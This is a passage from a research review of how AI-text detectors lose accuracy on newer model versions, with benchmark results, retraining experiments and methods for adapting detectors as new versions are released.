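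The decline varied widely by kind of text, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, most of Fast-DetectGPT's loss came from news, where its AUROC fell from 0.90 on the May 2024 version to 0.72 on the November version. On reworded social media posts, its AUROC barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.57. On Claude Haiku's peer reviews, it fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

RADAR's AUROC on the same peer reviews rose from 0.67 to 0.82. Haiku's reviews had apparently become more like human ones in the property that Fast-DetectGPT measures and less like them in the properties that RADAR had learned. On GPT-4, RADAR's AUROC fell by 0.07 while Fast-DetectGPT's stayed level, so neither detector was consistently more durable.

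The results depended heavily on the model family. EMG was negative for all 14 detectors on Claude Haiku and for 13 on GPT-4o, but positive for 12 on Llama 3 and for 10 on Qwen. A detector can have a good EMG without being useful, because one that always performs at chance would score 0, which is better than Fast-DetectGPT's score on GPT-4o. Entropy, an old zero-shot method, has the best average EMG in the benchmark, but its AUROC was only 0.39 in a separate experiment on fine-tuned Llama 2 models.

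Yu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy for trained detectors, adding text from the first version of a model family to the training data. This raised the AUROC of one detector, Text Fluoroscopy, by about 0.05 on later GPT-4 versions and by between 0.002 and 0.018 on later versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Model size and release date

A new release often differs from the previous one in size, which can also affect detection. The EMG for the Llama 3 family mixes the effects of size and release date, because its base is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and it averages models with 1, 3 and 70 billion. Fast-DetectGPT's EMG for the family is +1.1, a slight improvement that comes entirely from the two small Llama 3.2 models, on which its AUROC was 0.94 and 0.93. Between the two 70-billion-parameter models, which differ in release date but not in size, its AUROC fell from 0.89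 to 0.88.

Two other families have the same problem. The GPT-4o score includes GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released two months after the first GPT-4o. Without it, Fast-DetectGPT's EMG would be −4.9 instead of −3.6. The Claude Haiku score includes Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model from the same generation as the first Haiku. Fast-DetectGPT did only slightly worse on Opus than on that Haiku, so including Opus makes the EMG −13.2, about half the −25.6 that the later Haiku alone would give.

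Yu and colleagues compared models such as Opus and Haiku and concluded that the more advanced models in a family are harder to detect. The pruned Llama 2 models are a clear exception. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on the unpruned 7-billion-parameter chat model but 0.61 on a version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, which surely produces worse text.

A mismatch between the generator and the scoring model explains this better. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model, an ordinary Llama 2, with a pruned one. The average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.89 on pruned generators and fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, on fine-tuned ones. The text was the same, so the earlier failure was due to the detector. A real user would probably see a smaller gain, because the new scoring model was closely related to the generators.

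The Qwen models tested all have 7 billion parameters, and neither Fast-DetectGPT nor RADAR got worse at detecting their text over three generations. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their models, so researchers cannot control for size in the families where detection declined most. The steep decline on Claude Haiku could reflect a bigger model, new training data, a different style of post-training or all of these.

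### More stable detectors

If a new version wrote more like people in every way, all detectors should become less accurate on it. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors, including their own, on successive model versions in EvoBench. Their detector uses a small language model to assign a probability to each token, then treats the probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording, and separates quick fluctuations from slow ones. A neural network classifies the resulting picture. They trained the detector on text from RAID, whose newest generators date from 2023, so its training data included nothing from the GPT-4o and Claude versions.

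The table gives each detector's average AUROC across the versions of a model family, followed by the largest change in AUROC between versions. The changes are absolute values, so they do not show whether the detector got better or worse.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect (base) | 0.85, changed by 0.01 | 0.88, changed by 0.07 | 0.78, changed by 0.09 |
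| Binoculars | 0.84, changed by 0.03 | 0.84, changed by 0.06 | 0.80, changed by 0.08 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76, changed by 0.07 | 0.80, changed by 0.10 | 0.74, changed by 0.11 |
| RADAR | 0.79, changed by 0.03 | 0.78, changed by 0.07 | 0.73, changed by 0.03 |
| RepreGuard | 0.66, changed by 0.02 | 0.64, changed by 0.02 | 0.63, changed by 0.03 |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC varied almost eight times as much as WaveDetect's across the same versions of GPT-4o. WaveDetect was built only on older text, yet its AUROC barely changed with the updates. A good part of the decay in the EvoBench table is therefore specific to Fast-DetectGPT.

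On Claude Sonnet, by contrast, the score of every detector in the table with a reasonable average changed by at least 0.06, including WaveDetect's. Since those detectors work in different ways, the Sonnet updates probably altered the text more deeply than the GPT-4o updates did. RepreGuard, which classifies text by the internal activity of a language model, was the steadiest on Sonnet, but its average was only 0.64, so its score had little room to fall.

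Liu and colleagues added deliberately disguised text to the training data for a second WaveDetect model. This model resisted disguises better, but its AUROC was lower on all four families they tested and averaged 0.81 on GPT-4o. Training a detector to resist evasion can therefore make it worse at detecting ordinary text from new versions.

### How many texts the detectors miss

Tufts and colleagues tested seven detectors on text from four models that were current in 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. They set the false positive rate at 1% and chose datasets that the detectors' developers had not used. In the pooled results, Binoculars caught 58% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 49%. The three trained detectors each caught 11% or less. RADAR, which had been steady on EvoBench, caught 5%.

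Tufts and colleagues also looked for a link between a model's quality and how easily its text is detected. GPT-4o scored far higher than the other three models in Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. But the detectors' average AUROC over seven tasks was 0.55 on GPT-4o and 0.56 on Mistral, which had one of the lowest Arena scores. These results don't support the idea that better answers are much harder to detect, though four models from a single year aren't enough to show a trend over time.

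Tufts and colleagues then swapped the scoring models inside the zero-shot detectors. Most swaps made little difference, but Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught noticeably fewer machine-written texts when they used GPT-2, the oldest scoring model tested. This fits the view that scoring models become less effective as they get older, though the researchers say it needs more research.

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a University of Waterloo master's thesis, tested Binoculars on a longer series of models, four from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Each model wrote scientific articles from a title and stories from a prompt, and the OpenAI models also wrote news from a summary. The table shows the share of texts that Binoculars caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

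| Generator | Released | Academic | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 49% | not tested | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11% | not tested | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5% | not tested | 62% |
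| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 6% | not tested | 81% |

Most of the loss came in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for OpenAI and between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic's academic text. After that, the figures both rose and fell. Binoculars looks so stable on EvoBench partly because EvoBench has no version as old as GPT-3.5. The choice of measure is the other reason, since on academic text from GPT-4.1, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.93 but caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

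Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance in sampling. David had about 2,000 human texts of each kind for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but only about 330 for GPT-4.1 and 400 for o4-mini and the Claude models. With 400 human texts, the four that look most machine-like determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The fall from 62% to 0% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 5% and 6% is not meaningful.

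RoBERTa classifiers that David trained on each model in turn caught at least 95% of that model's texts in every kind of writing, at the same false positive rate. Newer models' text as a whole is therefore still statistically different from human writing. David's suggestion that the two have come to resemble each other may be true of the property that Binoculars measures.

David also tested classifiers trained on one model on text from the others in its family. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 97% of GPT-3.5's texts, 92% of GPT-4o's, 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. The detector's age can't explain the gap between the last two, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month. O4-mini is a small model designed to reason at length before it answers, so the comparison again mixes the effects of age and model type.

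A classifier trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's texts, so training on a recent OpenAI model and testing on older ones worked better than the reverse. David sees this as a general pattern, but the Anthropic results don't support it. A classifier trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of the newer Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught only 48% of Opus's.

### Rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2026

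In the most recent test, reported in a supplement, Nakajima and Mizuno ran four public detectors (OpenAI's 2019 detector, RADAR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars) on their collection of rewritten scientific abstracts. They used the published detectors unchanged, again at a false positive rate of 1%. The collection has 3,955 rewrites from each of the 23 model versions, so these figures have much less sampling error than the EvoBench or Waterloo ones.

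All four detectors did very badly. Their median TPR over the 23 versions was 0.1% for OpenAI's detector, 0.5% for RADAR, 2.5% for Binoculars and 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. Their median AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, so a looser threshold would not have made them reliable. The table shows the TPR for ten of the versions.

| Version | Date | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
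| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 2.9% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8.3% | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17.0% | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer | August 2026 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 9.1% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
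| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 1.7% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% |

The trend in Binoculars' detection rate depends on the starting version. Binoculars caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, slightly more of GPT-4o's and none of GPT-5's. Across Meta's models, its detection rate rose until Llama 4, then fell sharply on Muse-Glimmer. Among Alibaba's models, the rate was highest on Qwen2.5, the oldest version tested, and fell to only 0.6% on Qwen3.5 before recovering slightly.

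Increasing model size can't explain the decline on Qwen, because the tested models shrank from 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 to 32 billion in Qwen3 and 27 billion in Qwen3.8. In EvoBench, Fast-DetectGPT caught text from smaller Llama models more easily than text from larger ones. If size had the same effect here, detection should have improved with each new Qwen version.

A true positive rate of 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1% is worse than chance, since flagging 1% of all texts at random would catch 1% of the rewrites. At this threshold, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were ten times as likely to flag a human abstract as one that GPT-4 had rewritten.

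### Decay, or a detector that never worked

A detector can only decay if it once worked on the same kind of text, produced with the same way of prompting. Binoculars once worked on academic articles written from a title. It caught 62% of GPT-3.5's articles but none of GPT-4o's. Fast-DetectGPT also once worked on Claude Haiku's peer reviews. OpenAI's 2019 detector never caught more than 1.7% of any version's rewritten abstracts, so it would be wrong to report that result as decay since GPT-4.

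Rewriting is probably one reason for the poor start, since a rewrite stays close to a human text. When Tufts and colleagues asked models to improve the clarity of human text instead of writing from scratch, the detectors that had done well caught markedly fewer of the results. Asking a model to sound as human as possible had little effect. EvoBench shows the same weakness with rewrites. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.98 for stories but 0.49, no better than chance, for reworded social media posts. That version was the oldest in the series, so later updates can't have caused this failure.

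Detection also depends on the subject and style of the text. Binoculars caught 99% of GPT-3.5's stories and 62% of its academic articles. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that five kinds of trained classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like those in their training set, and that all of them did worse on a different collection. The machine text in the two collections also came from different generators, ChatGPT and Mistral, so the kind of text may not explain the whole loss.

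A poor result on a new version is weak evidence of decay unless there is an earlier result under the same conditions to compare it with, because the kind of text can affect results as much as the model generation does. Binoculars, for example, falls from 99% on GPT-3.5's stories to zero on GPT-5's rewritten abstracts, but we can't tell from these two results how much of the fall is due to the newer model.

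The zero-shot detectors did poorly on GPT-4's rewrites, but Nakajima and Mizuno's series begins in June 2023 with GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the detectors worked on earlier models. In David's OpenAI series, the steepest fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The zero-shot detectors may have worked on GPT-3.5's rewritten abstracts and failed by the time of GPT-4, or they may never have worked on rewritten abstracts. Running them on GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts would show which is true.

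## Experiments that retrain detectors as new versions arrive

A journal whose off-the-shelf detector misses most rewritten abstracts could train its own on the kind of text it publishes, then retrain it as new models come out. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this policy in their main experiment. They used the same abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), along with rewrites by 23 model versions dated between June 2023 and August 2026 (14 from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba).

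### Four ways to maintain a detector

All the detectors in the experiment have the same design and train on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each. They differ only in which model versions produced the rewrites, and those versions always come from the same company as the version being judged. The table shows the share of rewrites the detectors caught under each of four training policies, at a false positive rate of 1%.

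| Versions in the training data | Situation it imitates | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The version being judged | A detector built for that version | Median of 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones | Retraining as soon as a version appears | Median of 99.3% |
| Earlier versions only | A new version's text arrives before the detector's makers have any to train on | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
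| The company's oldest version only | A detector that nobody updates | Frozen at GPT-4: at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and everything after it. Frozen at Qwen2.5: 86% for Qwen3.8 |

Even a journal that retrains after every release is in the third situation until it has retrained, because its detector has seen only earlier versions. This usually did little harm, and the median detection rate across the 18 versions was 95.4%. Detection was 94.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 99.2% for Meta's Llama 4, although both had new architectures. But when GPT-5 came out four months after GPT-4.1, a detector trained on all six earlier OpenAI versions missed almost three quarters of its rewrites. Detection was even lower for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's new Muse family. Detectors trained on these two versions caught 100.0% of GPT-5's rewrites and 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's, so the staleness loss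 was 73 percentage points for GPT-5 and 94 for Muse-Glimmer.

Retraining quickly restored detection. The detector trained on earlier versions, including GPT-5, caught 85.5% of rewrites by GPT-5.1, which was released three months after GPT-5, even though only about one in seven of its training rewrites, roughly 450, came from GPT-5.

Both collapses happened when a company started a new line of models. In OpenAI's series, the GPT-5 versions generate internal reasoning before they answer, unlike the GPT-4 versions. In Meta's series, Muse-Glimmer replaced the Llama models. The experiment can't show which part of the change mattered, because training data, size and post-training may all have changed at once.

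### Every detector against every version

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a separate detector on each of the 23 versions and tested it on all of them, for 529 results. Detectors transferred more reliably to models from the same period than to models from the same company. The detector trained on GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, though both are OpenAI models.

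Detectors trained on newer versions also often failed on older ones. The detectors for GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra each caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among the 104 pairs of versions from the same company with different release dates, the older version's detector caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the newer version's detector caught fewer than half of the older version's in 41.

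A journal that trains its detector only on text from the latest model therefore stops catching authors who use an older one. This matters in practice because all 23 versions were still available in September 2026, and published papers already contain text from many of them.

### Vocabulary distance

To explain the pattern, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often different versions use each word. They pooled all of a version's rewrites, counted the words and divided by the total. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in two versions' text, and M(w) is the average of the two, the vocabulary distance between the versions is

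JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose two versions used only the words "delve" and "explore", with "delve" making up 75% of the first version's words and 25% of the second's. M, the average of the two versions' word frequencies, would be 50% for each word. Each sum would be 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5 = 0.19, so the JSD would also be 0.19.

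For each of the 253 pairs of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno averaged the detection rates in the two directions and compared the average with the vocabulary distance. Pairs with a greater distance tended to have lower detection rates, with a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would be an exactly reversed order. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detection collapsed, were also the two whose vocabulary was farthest from that of any earlier version by the same company.

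The correlation was still −0.79 after adjustment for the time between releases, which might have explained it because versions released further apart tend to differ more in vocabulary. It was stronger within companies (−0.92) than between them (−0.74), and it held both for older detectors on newer text (−0.87) and for newer detectors on older text (−0.80).

A second detector makes it more plausible that vocabulary causes the failures, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. This detector uses only which words occur in each sentence, with no neural network. For each word, it compares the probability of finding it in a sentence from a rewrite with the probability of finding it in a human sentence, then combines these comparisons into a score. It caught a median of 92.9% of rewrites when trained on the version it judged, but only 4.4% of GPT-5's and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's when trained only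 on earlier versions. Vocabulary alone can therefore produce both the high detection rate and the sharp drop on new versions. The RoBERTa detector caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, which suggests that it also used features that changed less.

Nakajima and Mizuno propose the distance as an early warning because anyone can compute it from a sample of a new model's rewrites without training a detector. But an editor with a large enough sample to measure the distance well may already have enough text to retrain. In a smaller version of the experiment, 396 GPT-5 rewrites were enough to train a detector that caught 99.0% of the others.

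### Lighter rewriting

In the main experiment, the model rewrote each abstract from a list of key points, which discards much of the author's wording. Many authors probably ask for milder changes, so Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the experiment with two one-step prompts, one to rewrite the paragraph in academic language and the other to improve its clarity and coherence. They used only 500 abstracts for each prompt, and reran the original procedure on 500 abstracts for a fair comparison.

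| | Key points, all papers | Key points, 500 abstracts | "Academic language" | "Clarity and coherence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median caught by up-to-date detectors | 99.9% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 75.9% |
| Lowest rate for any version | 97.4% | 74.3% | 54.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5, up-to-date detector | 100.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5, earlier versions only | 26.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer, up-to-date detector | 97.4% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
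| Muse-Glimmer, earlier versions only | 3.8% | 2.6% | 15.3% | 7.1% |
| Correlation with vocabulary distance | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.66 | −0.73 |

The collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer appear under every prompt. The first row matters more to an editor, because it shows that with the mildest prompt, even a detector trained on exactly the right version missed about a quarter of the typical model's rewrites. Small training sets may explain some of these misses, since using all the papers instead of 500 raised Muse-Glimmer's figure from 84.6% to 97.4% under the original procedure. The rest presumably occur because a lightly edited abstract is still mostly the author's writing, so it differs less from the original.

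Changing the threshold didn't remove the collapses either. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors trained on earlier versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

These results all come from one type of text in one journal, written in English and edited for publication. The experiment left out Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini. Its human abstracts all date from 2018 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how often these detectors would flag what people write today.

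### Whether the signature moved or shrank

A detector's failure on GPT-5 could mean that GPT-5 writes more like a scientist than GPT-4 did, or that its writing differs from scientists' in ways that GPT-4's did not. The failures of newer detectors on older versions support the second explanation. If each new version had the same habits in a weaker form, a detector that catches the newest version should easily catch the oldest. GPT-2 fitted that pattern, since a classifier trained on its largest size also worked on the smaller ones. But the GPT-5.6 detectors catch almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so they must rely on features that GPT-4's text mostly lacks.

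In checks by Nakajima and Mizuno, two human raters compared 40 papers with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, without knowing which model had written each rewrite. They noted added hyphens in 30 of GPT-5's 40 rewrites and 5 of Llama's, and added em dashes in 13 of GPT-5's and none of Llama's. Llama had cut the word "we" in 28 rewrites and GPT-5 in 7. A detector that relied on a shortage of "we" would do well on Llama and badly on GPT-5, although both models depart from the original authors' style.

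The up-to-date detectors support the same conclusion, but the main experiment is a poor test of whether the gap between machine and human text is shrinking. All 23 versions score between 97.4% and 100%, and scores this close to the ceiling could hide a modest narrowing. The milder prompts are a better test because scores were lower. With them, up-to-date detectors caught 93.7% and 95.1% of GPT-5's rewrites, compared with medians of 88.1% and 75.9% across versions. GPT-5's rewrites were therefore easier to tell from human text than the typical version's, provided the detector had trained on GPT-5.

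Muse-Glimmer is a less clear case. It has the lowest score with an up-to-date detector in the main experiment, and its rewrites stay unusually close to the originals. They keep 90% of the numbers on average, the most of any version, and tie with Qwen2.5 for the highest average similarity in meaning. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from its text differing less from the originals. But Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so staying close to the original isn't simply a trait of newer models. Muse-Glimmer's score still falls from 97.4% with an up-to-date detector to 3.8% with an old one, and nearly all of that drop is due to the old detector being out of date.

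### Covering all versions at once

Since old and new versions are in use together, a journal needs to detect text from all of them. Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways of doing this. The first runs all 23 specialised detectors and flags an abstract if at least one of them flags it. The second trains a single pooled detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions.

Running 23 detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If each wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts and their errors are independent, together they will flag 1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21% of them. The errors were partly correlated, so the actual figure was 11.9%. At that rate, a batch of 900 human-written and 100 machine-written manuscripts would produce about 107 false flags, more than the number of correct ones.

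The pooled detector wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. A supplementary test added a third option that keeps the 23 detectors but gives them one joint threshold. It converts each detector's score into a percentile among human abstracts, takes the highest of the 23, and sets the threshold so that 1% of human abstracts exceed it.

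| | 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 23 detectors, joint threshold | One pooled detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts wrongly flagged | 11.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 rewrites caught | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 rewrites caught | 99.9% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 rewrites caught | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | 98.6% | 83.6% | 66.2% |

With a joint threshold, the 23 detectors miss one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and very few of any other version's. The choice is therefore less stark than the paper's abstract suggests, where the alternatives are flagging one in eight human-written abstracts or missing one in three of the newest version's rewrites. This approach requires running 23 models on every manuscript and adding another after each release. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, it erred in the same direction as the pooled detector,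 with very few false flags and many misses.

A lack of examples doesn't fully explain the pooled detector's trouble with Muse-Glimmer. Only about 138 of its 3,164 training rewrites came from that model, so Nakajima and Mizuno trained another pooled detector on every available rewrite, more than 72,000 in all. It missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites on average, and between 10.7% and 74.7% depending on how they split the papers. A detector trained on 396 Muse-Glimmer rewrites and no other machine text missed only 15.4%. Some of the larger pooled detectors even missed most rewrites by the versions they had trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno kept the learning rate and the number of training passes the same, and better settings might have helped.

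Training on several companies' models sometimes helped detectors catch an unfamiliar release. A detector trained on the 22 versions released before Muse-Glimmer caught 42.5% of its rewrites, compared with 3.8% for one trained only on Meta's earlier versions. For GPT-5, a detector trained on the 11 earlier versions from all three companies caught 26.7%, the same as one trained on OpenAI's versions alone. By the time Muse-Glimmer appeared, the training pool included the GPT-5 generation and recent Qwen models, and their writing may have resembled its own in some ways.

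### Adapting without labels

All these policies depend on someone noticing a release, generating text with the new model and retraining the detector. Ren and colleagues propose a method, test-time adaptation, that needs no labelled text from the new model. The detector retrains on unlabelled texts from the same stream it has to classify. The method relies on many people using the same few models. One text from an unfamiliar model may look human, but a few hundred in a batch resemble each other and can be recognised as a group.

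The main version of the method works as follows.

1. Collect texts that are certainly human, together with an unlabelled batch of recent submissions.
2. Train a classifier to separate the known human texts from the batch.
3. Estimate what share of the batch is human. Suppose 30% of the known human texts get a score above some high cut-off, and only 15% of the batch does. If machine texts never score that high, about half the batch must be human.
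4. Set aside that half of the batch, taking the texts with the most human-looking scores. Treat the others as machine-written and train the classifier again.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps.

Ren and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure finds the right classifier. It considers only classifiers that label all known human text as human, and among these it chooses the one that labels the smallest share of the batch as human. If h is the human share of the batch, and m is the share of its machine texts that a classifier mistakes for human, then

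share of the batch labelled human = h + (1 − h) × m

No classifier under consideration can reduce h, because the human texts in the batch come from the same distribution as the known ones. The total is therefore smallest when m is 0, meaning the classifier catches every machine text. The proof assumes that some available classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly. If a new model wrote as people do, the method would fail, as would any other.

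In their main test of new generators, Ren and colleagues classified single sentences from 2020 abstracts and from rewrites by five models, including Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. In almost every case, ordinary classifiers caught at least 89% of sentences by the model they were trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The adapted detectors came close to or exceeded the detection rates of classifiers trained on labeled sentences from the model being detected.

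They repeated the test on the RAID benchmark with four older models. MPT and GPT-2 are base models, and the other two are chat models. Each cell shows the share of machine texts the detector caught.

| Detector | GPT-2 text | MPT text | MPT-chat text | Llama-chat text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 74% |
| Trained on MPT | 85% | 99% | 42% | 47% |
| Trained on MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
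| Trained on Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 90% | 100% |
| Adapted to the model, without labels | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The detector trained on MPT did badly on texts from MPT's chat version, while the one trained on Llama's chat model caught 90% of them. Post-training apparently changed the features that detectors rely on more than switching to another company's model did. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiments in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, style depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the base model.

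Ren and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one model's text works better on another's when the two models write similar sentences. They measured similarity by the error rate of a simple classifier trained to tell the two models apart. Across the five models in the main test, the correlation between this error rate and detection performance was 0.755. This supports the vocabulary result with a different measure and different generators, though five models make only ten pairs.

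These detection rates aren't comparable with those at a 1% false positive rate, because Ren and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5. In the RAID test, the adapted detectors wrongly flagged between 3% and 13% of human texts, depending on the model, which is more than a journal could accept. The unlabelled batches in these tests were also half machine-written. At a journal with few machine-written submissions, the method would have far fewer machine-written texts to learn from, and a journal that receives manuscripts one at a time would have to wait for a batch.

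Ren and colleagues adapted detectors with ConDA, an existing method for transferring a classifier to new data. The adapted detectors worked on the model in the unlabelled batch but did poorly on models in neither the batch nor the labelled training data. Adapted detectors can therefore become outdated too, and need to be adapted again as new models are released.

### When the human text is out of date

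Retraining on new machine text does not account for changes in human writing. To measure these changes, Ren and colleagues supposed that chatbots had spread after 2010, which limited detectors to human text from that year. They then tested the detectors on abstracts up to 2020. People certainly wrote those abstracts, so any that a detector flags as machine-written is a false positive.

An ordinary classifier mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as machine-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written put the share at 2.3% for the 2010 sentences and 15.1% for the 2020 sentences.

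For this problem the adaptation works in reverse. Anyone can generate current machine text, so that becomes the known class, and the unlabelled batch supplies current human writing. An adapted detector recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020, while a variant that also used labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%. However, the first detector was worse than ordinary classifiers at catching machine text.

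The same drift may distort estimates of how many authors use language models today. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors estimated an increase in use more than three times as large as the adapted detector did. Nobody knows the true figure, but the simulation suggests the lower estimate is closer.

Human writing changes more slowly than machine text does when a new model is released, but it is harder to retrain a detector to account for that change. A developer can generate thousands of GPT-5 texts in an afternoon, while collecting text from 2026 that is certainly human may require paying people to write under supervision, and they might write differently when observed.

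### Smaller updates

A surprisingly small amount of labelled text from a new model may be enough to restore part of a detector's lost accuracy. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text in mathematical science, reports that its detectors did clearly worse on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out during the project. The researchers then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5 to the training data, about 1.5% of the total. At a threshold chosen to flag only 0.005% of human passages, the share of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs that the text detector caught rose from 27.4% to 64.5%. It still missed more than a third of them.

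Retraining a network on new text alone can make it worse on old text, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Multi-scale Feature Fusion-based Dynamic Framework using Continual Learning to Identify Text*, Sohail, Zan and colleagues reduce it by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier generators. Their detector reached average accuracies of 95.8% and 92.4% on two collections, but the text in them comes from old generators, the earliest being GPT-1.

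Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, avoid retraining the network at all. Their method, RidgeFT, names the source of a text, choosing between people and several models. It first trains a network on the sources available at the start and then freezes it. From then on the network only turns each text into a list of numbers, z, after some fixed adjustments. For each source, the program stores the number of texts and two sums:

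A = Σ z zᵀ and q = Σ z

A records how the numbers vary together, and q is their total. When a new model appears, the program computes these sums for the new model's texts and adds them to its records, without needing any of the old texts. It then weights the sources so that those with many texts don't dominate, and solves one set of linear equations for the new classifier:

W = (Ā + λI)⁻¹ B̄

Ā is the weighted sum of the A matrices, each column of B̄ is the weighted q of one source, and λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. This step doesn't change the frozen network, so the representation of the old sources stays the same.

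In the main test, RidgeFT started with five sources and added a sixth. Its average F1 score, which falls with missed texts and wrong attributions and is 1 when there are neither, was 0.886 over all six sources. For the new source, the score was 0.804, which was 0.107 higher than the best competing method's. In one set of scientific texts, overall performance barely changed when the researchers used only 5% of the new model's data.

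These results measure how well the method identifies a text's source, which is harder than separating human from machine text, so they can't be converted into a detection rate. The method also works only if the frozen network already captures whatever distinguishes the next model. The paper acknowledges that this will fail as new models diverge from the original ones, and recommends retraining the network periodically. The newest generators in its main tests were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, so those tests did not include a change as sharp as the one at GPT-5.

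## Outside tests of commercial detectors

Most schools, journals and publishers pay for a detector and rely on its maker to retrain it. Researchers have repeatedly tested three such services: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Pangram usually makes the fewest errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Pangram's monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026. The newsletter platform Substack has partnered with Pangram to let readers scan posts (CJR, 2026).

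### Seven versions in eight months

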